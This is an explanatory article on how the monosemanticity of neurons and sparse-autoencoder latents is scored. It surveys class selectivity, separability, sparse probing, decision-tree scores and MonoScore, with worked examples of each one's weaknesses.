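# Measuring neuron monosemanticity: scores, running estimates with forgetting, and what they show

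## What a monosemanticity score is meant to measure

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, by computing one long list of numbers after another. Each list is the output of a layer. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation on a given input is the number at that position. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how each list is computed from the one before, until the predictions are good, without anyone assigning a role to any particular neuron.

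Some neurons respond mainly to a single feature. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched EleutherAI's Pythia language models and found neurons that are active on French text and nearly inactive on other text. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, they held one of these neurons at zero. This raised the model's prediction error on French passages by 8 percent on average and hardly changed its error on other text.

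A monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature of the input. A feature here is a property that most people would recognise, such as "the text is French" or "this is Python code". A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names (a token is a word or a piece of one). An observer who sees this neuron fire has four possible explanations, whereas the firing of a neuron that responds only to French shows that the text is French. A monosemanticity score is any number meant to distinguish these two kinds of neuron, or to place a neuron somewhere between them.

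*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) uses "concept" for a property of the input and reserves "feature" for the activations, which is nearly the reverse of the usage here.

### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons. It deals with this through superposition, assigning each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little so that it can fit more of them than there are dimensions.

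Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using a small network that had to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other. At 80 percent sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged in a regular pentagon.

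Neighbouring corners of the pentagon lie 72° apart. If the first feature points along the first coordinate, the five features give that coordinate the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, which are the cosines of 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. A neuron in place of that coordinate would therefore respond to all five features. The next layer can still recover the first feature by subtracting 0.31 from the coordinate and replacing any negative result with zero. The first feature alone then leaves 0.69, and each of the others alone leaves zero. But when both neighbours occur together, their contributions add up to 0.62, which leaves a false reading of 0.31. Superposition is therefore worthwhile for rare features, which seldom occur together, but produces too many false readings for common ones.

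Something similar happens in real language models. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect the phrase "social security" and found three in one layer of a Pythia model. None of the three is specific to the phrase, since each also fires on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. But the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed.

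Many layers, however, apply a simple function to each coordinate separately, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. This distinguishes the coordinates from all other directions in the space and can encourage features to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates distinguished in this way, because they think it makes no sense to ask whether other coordinates are interpretable. Even so, they judged clean neurons to be rare in large language models.

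Because monosemantic neurons are rare, some researchers study the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE is a second network that learns to reconstruct the original network's activations by combining a few active units from a much larger set. These units are called latents, and researchers hope that each one will be closer to monosemantic than the neurons are.

Single neurons may still be worth scoring. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many units are needed to account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. About 200 neurons were nearly enough, and SAE latents did no better by this measure. The result means that neurons are a more promising unit of analysis than many researchers had come to think, although these 200 are not necessarily monosemantic, since a behaviour can depend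 on a small number of neurons that each do several things.

### The ideal definition, and what it leaves open

Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, write down what a perfectly monosemantic neuron would be. Sort all inputs into sets C₁, …, Cₘ, one for each feature, so that every input belongs to exactly one set. Let act(z, x) equal 1 if input x activates neuron z, and 0 if it does not. Then z is monosemantic if there is some feature j such that

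act(z, x) = 1 for every x in Cⱼ, and act(z, x) = 0 for every x outside Cⱼ.

So the French neuron would have to be active on every French text and on no other text. This is stricter than the prose definition from Wang and colleagues, which requires only that the neuron stay inactive outside its set. A neuron that fires on French nouns but not on French verbs would meet the prose definition but fail the formula. The French neurons of Gurnee and colleagues also fail the formula, because they fire on French names, and on other tokens with strong French associations, in text that is not French. Taken literally, then, the definition excludes the standard example of a monosemantic neuron. Gurnee and colleagues think that these exceptions if anything confirm what the neuron is mainly for, which seems fair. But any usable score then has to measure how far a neuron is from the ideal instead of checking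 whether it attains it.

Two things have to be in place before anyone can measure that distance, and neither is.

The first is a rule for when a neuron counts as active. Neurons fluctuate a little on every input, so act(z, x) needs a threshold. Wang and colleagues propose to call a neuron active when its activation is far enough from its own mean, but concede that nobody knows how to set that distance, whether as one value for all neurons or a separate value for each. Others count any activation above zero. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) uses this rule to find neurons tied to particular languages, and *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) still does.

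Zero is a natural threshold if inactive neurons output exactly zero, but in many current models they don't. Suppose a neuron's activations cluster around 0.2 on German and around 0.9 on French. The above-zero rule treats the two languages alike, even though the activations are clearly different. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) makes this objection and compares the whole distribution of activations in each language instead. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, show a real neuron that is a harder case for the rule. It is tied to English, but its average activation is well above zero and its activation drops on English text.

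Negative activations can also carry their own information. Arora and colleagues studied one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on addition problems, treating its positive and negative activations separately. The negative side's influence on the answer separated sums ending in 7 from other sums almost perfectly (0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The positive side was a weaker signal for sums ending in 6, at 0.81. A rule that counts only positive values as active would miss the stronger signal, and one that counts distance from the mean in either direction would not distinguish the two signals.

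The second missing piece is an agreed list of features. Wang and colleagues note that earlier studies used from about 100 to about 100,000 features, and the choice of list can change whether a neuron counts as monosemantic. A neuron that responds to both French and Italian may count as monosemantic if the list has a single entry for Romance languages, but not if it has one for each language. A list can also lack the relevant entry. An automatic labelling system had described the negative side of that addition neuron as responding to year formats in passages about US presidents and historical timelines. Someone working from a list of topics would have had little reason to test it on arithmetic.

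Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions of "feature" that might settle the list. A feature might be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", and every neuron is trivially monosemantic because it responds to the function it computes. A feature might be a property that humans understand, but this rules out properties that a network discovers before we do, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure that helps predict how proteins fold. Or a feature might be a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean towards this last definition but admit that it is slightly circular. The circularity is a more serious problem for scoring neurons than they suggest, because a definition that relies on monosemantic neurons cannot also serve as an independent test of which neurons are monosemantic.

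### What a score describes, and what it needs

Published scores address the difficulty in different ways, and they disagree partly because they measure different things.

A monosemanticity score can describe a single activation, a neuron, or a whole layer or model. The Monosemantic Scale of Wang and colleagues measures how unusual a neuron's activation is on one input, by dividing the squared distance of the activation from the neuron's past mean by its past variance. To score a neuron, their 2025 paper averages the activation scores over all inputs that share a feature, then takes the feature with the highest average. The same paper samples 1,000 neurons from each model and compares their scores across layers and model sizes. Yan and colleagues score a layer or model without scoring individual neurons, by measuring how strongly the activations produced by different inputs resemble one another.

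High scores for individual activations are easy to mistake for evidence that a neuron is monosemantic. A neuron that responds to five unrelated rare features will produce a very unusual activation on each, so all five activations can score highly even though the neuron is polysemantic.

Scores also differ in what a researcher must supply to compute them. Some need a labelled feature set, a collection of inputs already sorted by feature. For example, sparse probing, the method of Gurnee and colleagues, uses thousands of passages sorted by language to measure how well a neuron's activation predicts the label "French". Such scores come closest to the ideal definition, but they can only find features that somebody has labelled.

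Other scores, such as MonoScore, replace the labels with a measure of similarity. They take the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and use a separate model to measure how similar those inputs are. This avoids having to list the features beforehand, but the score depends on which inputs the model rates as similar. If the model rates a French recipe as close to an English recipe but far from a French contract, a neuron that responds to French will score badly.

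The remaining scores, including the Monosemantic Scale, use only the activations. They are easy to compute and work on any network, but they don't identify the feature. If a neuron's activation stays low for a thousand inputs and then jumps, such a score detects the jump but can't show whether French caused it.

There is also a proxy that uses only weights, not activations. In the pentagon, the next layer had to subtract 0.31 to bring the neighbouring features to zero, and would then have to multiply the remaining 0.69 by about 1.45 to bring it back up to 1. Crowding more features into the same space brings the neighbours closer and makes both corrections larger. Large input weights together with a large negative constant are therefore a sign of superposition, and Gurnee and colleagues found far more of this pattern in the first quarter of the layers than in the rest. The proxy is of limited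 use today because some models, including the Llama models, have no such constant.

### Scoring a finished model and scoring during training

Most of this work is offline. After training, the researcher freezes the weights, runs a set of inputs through the model and computes the scores from the stored activations. The researcher has time to choose the inputs as carefully as the budget allows, and every activation comes from the same network.

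Wang and colleagues could not work this way because they wanted to find and suppress monosemantic neurons while the network was still learning. They needed online scoring, which computes the score as each batch of training inputs passes through. Labels are usually unavailable at that point, and running a labelled collection through the network after every batch would be far too slow. SAEs are also a poor fit because, as Arora and colleagues point out, applying them throughout training adds computation. In practice, the remaining option is to compare a neuron's current activations with its earlier ones.

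A neuron's weights change after every batch, so an activation from early in training came from a different function of the input. Suppose a neuron's activations once averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and training has since moved the average to 2 without changing the spread. Measured against the old statistics, an ordinary activation of 2 is four standard deviations above the mean and looks like a rare event. Old activations can also make a rare event look more ordinary. If we pool the old and new activations in equal numbers, the mean is 1 and the variance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.12. An activation of 3.5 is three standard deviations above the mean by the current statistics, but only about 2.2 by the pooled ones.

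A neuron can become a good detector during training and later stop being one. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) tracked neurons that detect German in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, using copies its developers had saved during training. For each neuron and each saved copy, they collected 10,000 activations on German text and 10,000 on English, fitted a threshold to most of them and tested it on the rest. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged text that is German with the share of German text that is flagged. A perfect detector scores 1. At some point in training, 229 neurons reached 0.85 or more. Most of them did so around the tenth saved copy and had lost the ability by the fifteenth. The best, neuron 669 in layer 3, was still improving at the thirtieth copy, where it reached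 0.97.

Most of those 229 neurons stopped detecting German soon after the tenth copy, so a mean and variance gathered around then would have become outdated. Wang and colleagues give the same reason for gradually reducing the influence of old batches during training. After a set number of batches, each update keeps only a fixed share of the old mean and takes the rest from the new batch.

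## Scores that use labelled features

A researcher with a labelled feature set can compare a neuron's activations on one feature with its activations on the rest, and there are several ways to turn that comparison into a number. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, write that researchers still do not agree on how to define or measure monosemanticity in SAEs. Two of the labelled scores can even rank the same pair of neurons in opposite orders.

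### Comparing average responses

The simplest approach is to average a neuron's activations over the inputs in each class and see how far the highest average stands above the others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this for image classifiers, using an index adapted from neuroscience. If μ_max is the highest class average and μ_rest is the average activity across all the other classes, the class selectivity index is

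(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

It is 0 if the neuron's average is the same for every class and 1 if the neuron is active for one class only. In convolutional networks, Morcos and colleagues score a whole feature map instead of a single neuron. A feature map is the grid of numbers that one filter produces as it moves across the image, and they average over the grid first. (*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity*, a 2017 paper, uses the same name for a different index, which it builds from the class labels of the images that activate a neuron most strongly.)

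The index's range from 0 to 1 depends on activations never being negative, which was true of the networks Morcos and colleagues studied. With averages of 1 and −0.5, the index would be 1.5/0.5 = 3. The index can also be too low for a neuron that signals a feature by dropping, like the English neuron of Wang and colleagues. Suppose a neuron averages 5 on nine languages and 0 on English. The highest average is 5 and the average of the other nine is 40/9 = 4.44, so the index is only 0.56/9.44 = 0.06, even though the neuron distinguishes English perfectly.

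A more serious problem is that averaging over the other classes can hide a second response. If a neuron responds with strength 1 to two of n classes and with 0 to the rest, μ_max is 1, μ_rest is 1/(n − 1), and the index simplifies to (n − 2)/n. With ten classes this is 0.8. With a thousand classes, as in the ImageNet collection of photographs, it is 0.998, although the neuron responds equally to two classes that may have nothing in common.

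Another limitation, which Morcos and colleagues point out, is that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low class selectivity score. They therefore also computed mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class, in whatever form. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations within each training batch, lowered the class selectivity of the feature maps but raised their mutual information.

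Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, add up the competing responses instead of averaging them. They knew every feature because they had made the features up. Their inputs contained 512 artificial features, compressed at random into 64 numbers, and in the main task a small network had to recover the original 512. To score a neuron, they presented each feature alone at full strength and recorded the neuron's activation, hⱼ for feature j. The score is

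r = max hⱼ / (δ + Σ max(0, hⱼ)),

where the sum runs over all the features and δ is a tiny constant, 10⁻¹⁰, that prevents division by zero when a neuron never fires. Negative activations count as zero in the sum. A neuron that responds to a single feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to all 512 scores 1/512.

Jermyn and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic if r is above 0.999, and say that the exact threshold is arbitrary. It is strict, because the responses to the other 511 features can total only about a thousandth of the strongest response, or roughly two millionths each if they are equal. The threshold is workable only because these neurons can output exactly zero, and many of them did so for every feature but one. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one neuron above the threshold and five had two. The other four features had neurons scoring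 between 0.9 and 0.999, so a looser threshold would not have changed the results much.

The ratio is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody can present "French" alone. Every French text also has a topic, a style and a grammar. In practice, the neuron's average response to texts with each label replaces its response to the feature alone, so the ratio can be compared with the class selectivity index.

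Suppose a neuron's average responses to three features are 8, 2 and 0. The class selectivity index compares the largest response, 8, with the average of the other two, 1, which gives (8 − 1)/(8 + 1) = 7/9, or about 0.78. The toy-model ratio divides the largest response by the sum of all three, which gives 8/10 = 0.80.

The values are close only because the list is short. If we add seven more features that the neuron does not respond to, the ratio stays at 0.80 because the sum is still 10, but the average of the other responses falls from 1 to 2/9, which raises the index to 0.95. The two scores also have different minimums. A neuron with responses of 8, 8 and 8 has an index of 0 and a ratio of 0.33. With non-negative responses and a fixed list of features, both scores depend only on how large the other responses are in total relative to the strongest one, so they rank neurons in the same order.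 However, a threshold chosen for one score does not carry over to the other, and index values from lists of different lengths are not comparable.

### Comparing whole distributions

Averages don't show how spread out the activations are. Two features with average activations of 2 and 3 may have activations that never overlap or that are almost impossible to tell apart. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compare the full distributions instead.

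They first listed the 80 neurons with the highest average activation for each feature in a labelled set and calculated the overlap between the lists. For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38 percent in the language model Gemma-2-2B and about 18 percent in an SAE trained on it. They considered this measure too coarse because a neuron can be active for several features but at clearly different levels. They argued that such a neuron may still count as monosemantic.

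Their concept separability score is built on that view. Let f₁, …, f_k be the distributions of a neuron's activation for k features, let M be the average of these distributions, and let H be entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain a value is. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD = H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(fᵢ),

and the neuron's score is √(JSD / log₂ k). It is 0 if all k distributions are identical and 1 if none of them overlap. The score for a layer is the average over its neurons.

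If the k features are equally common, the divergence equals the mutual information, which is the number of bits that one activation provides about which feature the input carries. Identifying the feature completely takes log₂ k bits. So a neuron scores higher for carrying information about many features, which is not the same as responding to only one.

Suppose one neuron's activation is always near 1 for world news, 2 for business, 3 for science and 4 for sport. Its activation identifies the topic every time, so it scores 1. A second neuron's activation is always near 4 for sport and near 0.01 for the other three topics. This shows only whether the topic is sport, which provides 0.81 of the 2 bits needed to identify the topic, so the neuron scores √(0.81/2) = 0.64. The toy-model ratio reverses the order, giving the sport neuron 0.99 and the first neuron 4/10 = 0.40. The sport neuron is much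 closer to the usual meaning of "monosemantic".

The discrepancy grows with the number of features. With 14 features, a perfect detector of one of them provides 0.37 of the 3.81 bits needed and scores 0.31, below the 0.405 average that Fereidouni and colleagues report for Gemma on a set with 14 categories.

A special rule partly corrects for this by assigning a score of 1 to any neuron whose activations all belong to a single feature. The rule corrects the ideal neuron's score but creates a jump in the scores. The sport neuron gets 1 under the rule if its activation on other topics is exactly zero, but the formula gives it 0.64 if that activation is 0.01.

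The table shows the average scores Fereidouni and colleagues obtained for Gemma-2-2B and for two SAEs, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

| Labelled set | Number of features | Base model | SAE, 16,000 latents | SAE, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 4 | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 4 | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 6 | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 14 | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
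| Types of named entity | 7 | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The SAEs score higher on every set, and so does an SAE for a second model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. But some of the gap may come from the special rule, which can easily apply to SAE latents because they are zero on most inputs, whereas Fereidouni and colleagues note that every neuron in the base model is active on every input.

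The choice of neurons also favours the SAEs. The base-model "neurons" are coordinates of the hidden state, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They are not neurons in the stricter sense of Elhage and colleagues, because no function acts on each coordinate separately. The comparison therefore doesn't show how SAE latents would fare against the kind of neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found responding to French text.

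The table also doesn't isolate the effect of width, because the larger SAE is sparser, with 93 latents active at a time against 116. Sparsity seems to matter at least as much as width. Fereidouni and colleagues tested another SAE of the larger width with 197 active latents, and it scored below the table's narrower SAE on three of the five sets, including news topics, where it scored 0.626 against 0.650.

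The score has a practical use. Fereidouni and colleagues weakened only the activations typical of one feature and measured how much more accuracy the model lost on that feature than on the others. This difference correlated with separability at 0.77 across both models, their SAEs and all five labelled sets. The base models are low on both measures, so part of the correlation may reflect the gap between base models and SAEs. Still, a feature should be easier to remove when its activations occupy a range of their own, even in a neuron that responds to four topics at four different activation levels.

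### Predicting one feature

The class selectivity index, the toy-model ratio and the separability score start from a neuron and compare its responses to several features, whereas sparse probing starts from one feature and looks for the neurons that best predict it. Gurnee and colleagues train a probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of activations to predict whether the feature is present, with at most k nonzero weights. With k = 1, the probe can use only one neuron.

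Trying every possible set of neurons would take too long, so the researchers first shortlist neurons by their mean difference. This is the absolute difference between a neuron's average activation on inputs with the feature and on inputs without it. A neuron that averages 0.9 on French text and 0.2 on other text has a mean difference of 0.7. The mean difference has no upper limit and depends on the neuron's scale. If we multiplied all its activations by ten, the mean difference would be 7, but the neuron would be no better at detecting French.

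After selecting the neurons, Gurnee and colleagues train a new probe on them and test it on inputs they had set aside. Their main measure is the F1 score, which Quirke and colleagues also used. It combines precision, P, the share of flagged inputs that really have the feature, with recall, R, the share of inputs with the feature that the probe flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The combined score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron responds to something narrower than the label, such as French nouns. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron either responds to something broader or is polysemantic, and these scores alone are not enough to tell which. One neuron in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters fired on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles.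 It is hard to tell whether that is one unfamiliar grammatical feature or several familiar ones.

Results for larger values of k are similarly ambiguous. If no single neuron predicts "athlete" well but several together do, the feature may be in superposition, or the model may have a separate monosemantic neuron for each sport.

A neuron's F1 score depends heavily on which inputs are used as negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are all names of other people, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for politics in general. If they are random tokens, it can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for people, because few random tokens refer to people.

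They ran into the problem themselves when probing for 21 two-word phrases such as "prime factors". Their negative examples were pairs that shared only one of the two words, and many single neurons separated the phrases from these pairs almost perfectly. But on a much larger body of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

F1 scores can be misleading for rare features even when the negative examples are a fair random sample. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations and section headings for the rest.

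For example, suppose a collection has 1,000 title tokens and 2 million other tokens, of which 2,000 are in section headings. A neuron fires on all the title and heading tokens and nothing else. A test set with the 1,000 title tokens and 1,000 random others will contain about one heading token, so precision and F1 are both above 0.999. On the full collection, the neuron fires 3,000 times and only 1,000 of these are on titles, so precision is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5. The high test score is harmless here because "title or heading" is a sensible feature, but F1 on the test set would have been just as high if the 2,000 heading tokens had been the names of chemicals instead.

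### Checking that no other unit carries the feature

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, want a single unit to predict the feature well and add the condition that the other units predict it badly. They apply their feature monosemanticity score to SAE latents, but the same calculation works for neurons.

The calculation uses a decision tree, a classifier that sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, each about whether one latent is above some value. The first question uses the latent that best separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it. Call the accuracy of that latent alone a₀. Härle and colleagues then remove it, train a new tree, and record the accuracy a₁ of the best latent that remains. The local score is

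L = 2(a₀ − a₁).

If one latent is always right and the rest are no better than guessing, L is 2(1 − 0.5) = 1. For the global score, they return to the original tree and let it use more and more latents until it is almost always right. If this takes n steps, and cᵢ is the accuracy at step i, then

G = 1 − (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − a₀).

G is 1 if the extra latents add nothing. The score for one feature is a₀ × (L + G)/2, and Härle and colleagues average this over all the features they test.

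For an SAE trained on a Llama 3 model, the paper reports a₀ = 0.75, L = 0.10 and G = 0.79. The formula gives 0.75 × 0.89/2 = 0.33. The paper gives 0.34, presumably because it rounds later. The low L means that removing the best latent lowered accuracy by only five percentage points, so another latent was nearly as good.

In their main experiment they used labels for toxic language, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as phone numbers. An ordinary SAE averaged 0.27. A guided SAE, which they trained with the labels so that each feature would have its own latent, averaged 0.52. The guided SAE's higher score is to be expected, since it was trained for what the score measures. The ordinary SAE was also unusually dense, with 2,048 of its 24,576 latents active at a time, and the results of Fereidouni and colleagues suggest that this would lower its score.

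The value of 0.27 is also close to what an SAE would score if its latents contained no information about a feature. Every accuracy would then be 0.5, so L would be 0, but G would be 1 because adding latents would never help. The score would be 0.5 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25. An SAE whose latents contain some information can score even lower. One pretrained SAE scored 0.24 on the private-information labels, although its best latents were right 64 percent of the time on average, because combinations of latents did better still and this lowered G.

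Härle and colleagues also tried replacing the ordinary average of L and G with their harmonic mean, 2LG/(L + G), which is 0 whenever L or G is 0. With the harmonic mean, the ordinary SAE averaged 0.03 and the guided one 0.38. They prefer the ordinary average because it gives credit for one component when the other is low, and because the harmonic mean is sensitive to noise near zero. The concern about noise is fair, but the harmonic mean has the considerable advantage of giving a useless latent a score of 0.

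"Monosemantic" usually means that a latent responds to only one feature, but both versions of the score measure whether only one latent detects the feature. If two latents each detect French perfectly and respond to nothing else, both are monosemantic. But removing one leaves the other, so L is 0 and the score is 1 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. This is plausible, since Jermyn and colleagues found five features with two monosemantic neurons each. A latent that detects toxic language perfectly but also fires on recipes can still score 1 if the labelled set contains no recipes.

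### The cost of labels

Labelling takes work, which limits how many features a study can test. Gurnee and colleagues covered a little over 100 features. Härle and colleagues covered 26 and warn that supervising many concepts quickly becomes impractical. A researcher can be sure that the list of features is complete only in a toy model.

In practice, the scores also require a frozen model, so Wang and colleagues could not use them during training. Image classifiers are a partial exception because their training images already have class labels. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) computes the class selectivity index on every small batch during training to encourage or discourage selectivity.

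A single missing label can greatly change a score. Suppose the neuron with responses of 8, 2 and 0 also has an average response of 8 to a fourth, unlabelled feature. Its class selectivity index would still be 0.78 and its toy-model ratio 0.80, but labelling the fourth feature would lower them to 0.41 and 0.44.

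## Scores based on how alike the activating inputs are

A score needs no labels if it measures how similar the inputs that activate a neuron are. Photographs that activate a neuron that responds to koalas will look more alike than photographs that activate one that responds to both phones and rulers. These scores differ in how they measure similarity, and each has the weaknesses of the measure it uses.

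### MonoScore

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, built such a score for image models. They call it the MonoSemanticity score, which later work shortened to MonoScore. To score one neuron, they first run N images through the model and rescale the neuron's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

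ãₙ = (aₙ − min a) / (max a − min a).

They then pass the same images through a separate pretrained model, the encoder, which turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for images with similar content. The similarity sₙₘ of images n and m is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Finally, each pair of images gets the weight ãₙãₘ, and the score is the weighted average similarity over all pairs of different images:

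MonoScore = Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ / Σ ãₙãₘ.

A pair of images with scaled activations of 1 and 0.9 gets a weight of 0.9, and a pair with 1 and 0.1 gets 0.1. With these weights, researchers don't have to decide how many of the top images to compare, which would be hard because some neurons are much more specialised than others.

Pach and colleagues applied the score to CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, and to SAEs trained on its layers. Their encoder was DINOv2, which learned from images alone. The best coordinate in each CLIP layer they tested scored 0.01. The best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.86 in SAEs with no more latents than the layer had coordinates, and 1.00 in SAEs 64 times as wide.

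The averages are much lower. For CLIP's last layer, they range from 0.12 to 0.23 in the paper's 2025 preprint, depending on the SAE's width and design. Sparsity made a bigger difference. SAEs with about one active latent per image averaged 0.37, and those with about 50 averaged 0.07. But the sparser SAEs reproduced only 31 percent of the variation in CLIP's activations, compared with 75 percent for the less sparse ones.

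A perfect score can also mean very little. If a latent is active on only two images, its score is their similarity, so two copies of the same photograph give a score of 1.

Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgement by showing people two grids of 16 photographs, each with the images that most strongly activated one neuron or latent. They asked which grid's images looked more alike and focused on the same thing. Three people answered each of 1,000 questions, and the majority agreed with MonoScore 82.8 percent of the time. Agreement was 56.6 percent, little better than guessing, when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100 percent when they differed by more than 0.8. The researchers balanced the questions so that small and large differences were about equally common, but two latents picked at random would usually have closer scores, so people would probably agree with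 MonoScore less often. The participants saw only the images with the strongest activations, whereas MonoScore also includes those with weak ones.

Rescaling the activations makes the contrast between SAE latents and CLIP's own coordinates less informative than it looks. Suppose a neuron outputs 4 on 50 photographs of koalas and 0 on 49,950 others. The scaled activations are 1 and 0, so only pairs of koala photographs count and the neuron scores highly. Now suppose its activation is −1 on one of the other photographs. The koalas still get 1, but every image that was at 0 moves up to 0.2. A pair of these images has a weight of only 0.04, but there are about 1.25 billion such pairs, so their total weight is about 50 million, compared with 1,225 for the koala pairs. The score therefore falls to roughly the average similarity of any two photographs, although the neuron detects koalas as well as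 before.

SAE latents avoid this because they are exactly zero on most images and never negative, whereas CLIP's coordinates take both signs. Many of CLIP's coordinates may well be polysemantic, and Pach and colleagues show one whose top images range from phones to rulers, but a score of 0.01 is weak evidence that a coordinate is polysemantic.

The preprint's other figures fit this explanation. CLIP's coordinates averaged 0.0135 with little variation, and when a smaller CLIP model replaced DINOv2 as the encoder, the same coordinates averaged about 0.48. Each value is probably close to the similarity its encoder gives to two unrelated photographs. On another collection, Filus and Pokuciński measured this baseline and found an average similarity of 0.52 for a CLIP model, 0.33 for BLIP2, which also combines images and text, and 0.07 for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. A MonoScore of 0.5 is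 therefore unremarkable with CLIP as the encoder but high with DINOv3. Changing the encoder seems to affect rankings less than values, since in the preprint people agreed with CLIP-based scores about as often as with DINOv2-based ones.

An encoder also compares whole images, not just the part that activates the neuron. If a neuron responds only to the colour red, and photographs of red cars, apples and jackets have an average similarity of 0.4, its score is about 0.4. A neuron that responds equally to 50 photographs of koalas and 50 of hockey matches can get the same score. If the similarity is 0.8 within each group and 0 between the groups, 2,450 of the 4,950 pairs are within a group, so the score is 0.8 × 2,450/4,950 = 0.40. The average alone can't distinguish one varied group of images from two uniform ones.

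### Computing MonoScore in a single pass

For every pair of images, the program has to compute a similarity and update the totals for every neuron. N images form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of images roughly quadruples the work. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to compute exactly the same score while handling each image only once.

For one neuron, let aₙ now stand for the scaled activation on image n and hₙ for the image's embedding, scaled to length 1. The program keeps three running totals:

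u = Σ aₙ, v = Σ aₙ², w = Σ aₙhₙ.

The first two are numbers and w is a vector as long as an embedding. Multiplying out the squared length of w gives every image paired with itself, plus every pair of different images twice:

‖w‖² = Σ aₙ²(hₙ · hₙ) + 2 Σ aₙaₘ(hₙ · hₘ), where the last sum runs over pairs with n < m.

Because each embedding has length 1, hₙ · hₙ is 1 and the self-pairs add up to v. For the other pairs, hₙ · hₘ is the cosine similarity, so the last sum is the numerator of MonoScore, which must equal (‖w‖² − v)/2. Multiplying out u² in the same way gives (u² − v)/2 for the denominator. The halves cancel:

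MonoScore = (‖w‖² − v) / (u² − v).

Three embeddings in two dimensions are enough to check this. Let them be (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), with scaled activations of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. (A fourth image, with an activation of 0, supplies the minimum and adds nothing to any total.) The similarities are 0.6 for the first and second image, 0 for the first and third, and 0.8 for the second and third. The weights, in the same order, are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The pairwise formula gives

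(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.8) / (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.38/0.8 = 0.475.

For the single pass, u = 1.7, v = 1 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 1.29 and w = (1.3, 0.6), so ‖w‖² = 1.69 + 0.36 = 2.05. The score is (2.05 − 1.29)/(2.89 − 1.29) = 0.76/1.6 = 0.475.

The program can't rescale the activations until it has processed every image, because any image could have the lowest activation. One pass is still enough if the program computes its sums with the unscaled activations and also keeps the plain sum of the embeddings. If m is the lowest activation, then Σ(aₙ − m)hₙ = Σaₙhₙ − mΣhₙ, and similar corrections work for u and v. The program can skip dividing by the range, because that changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor.

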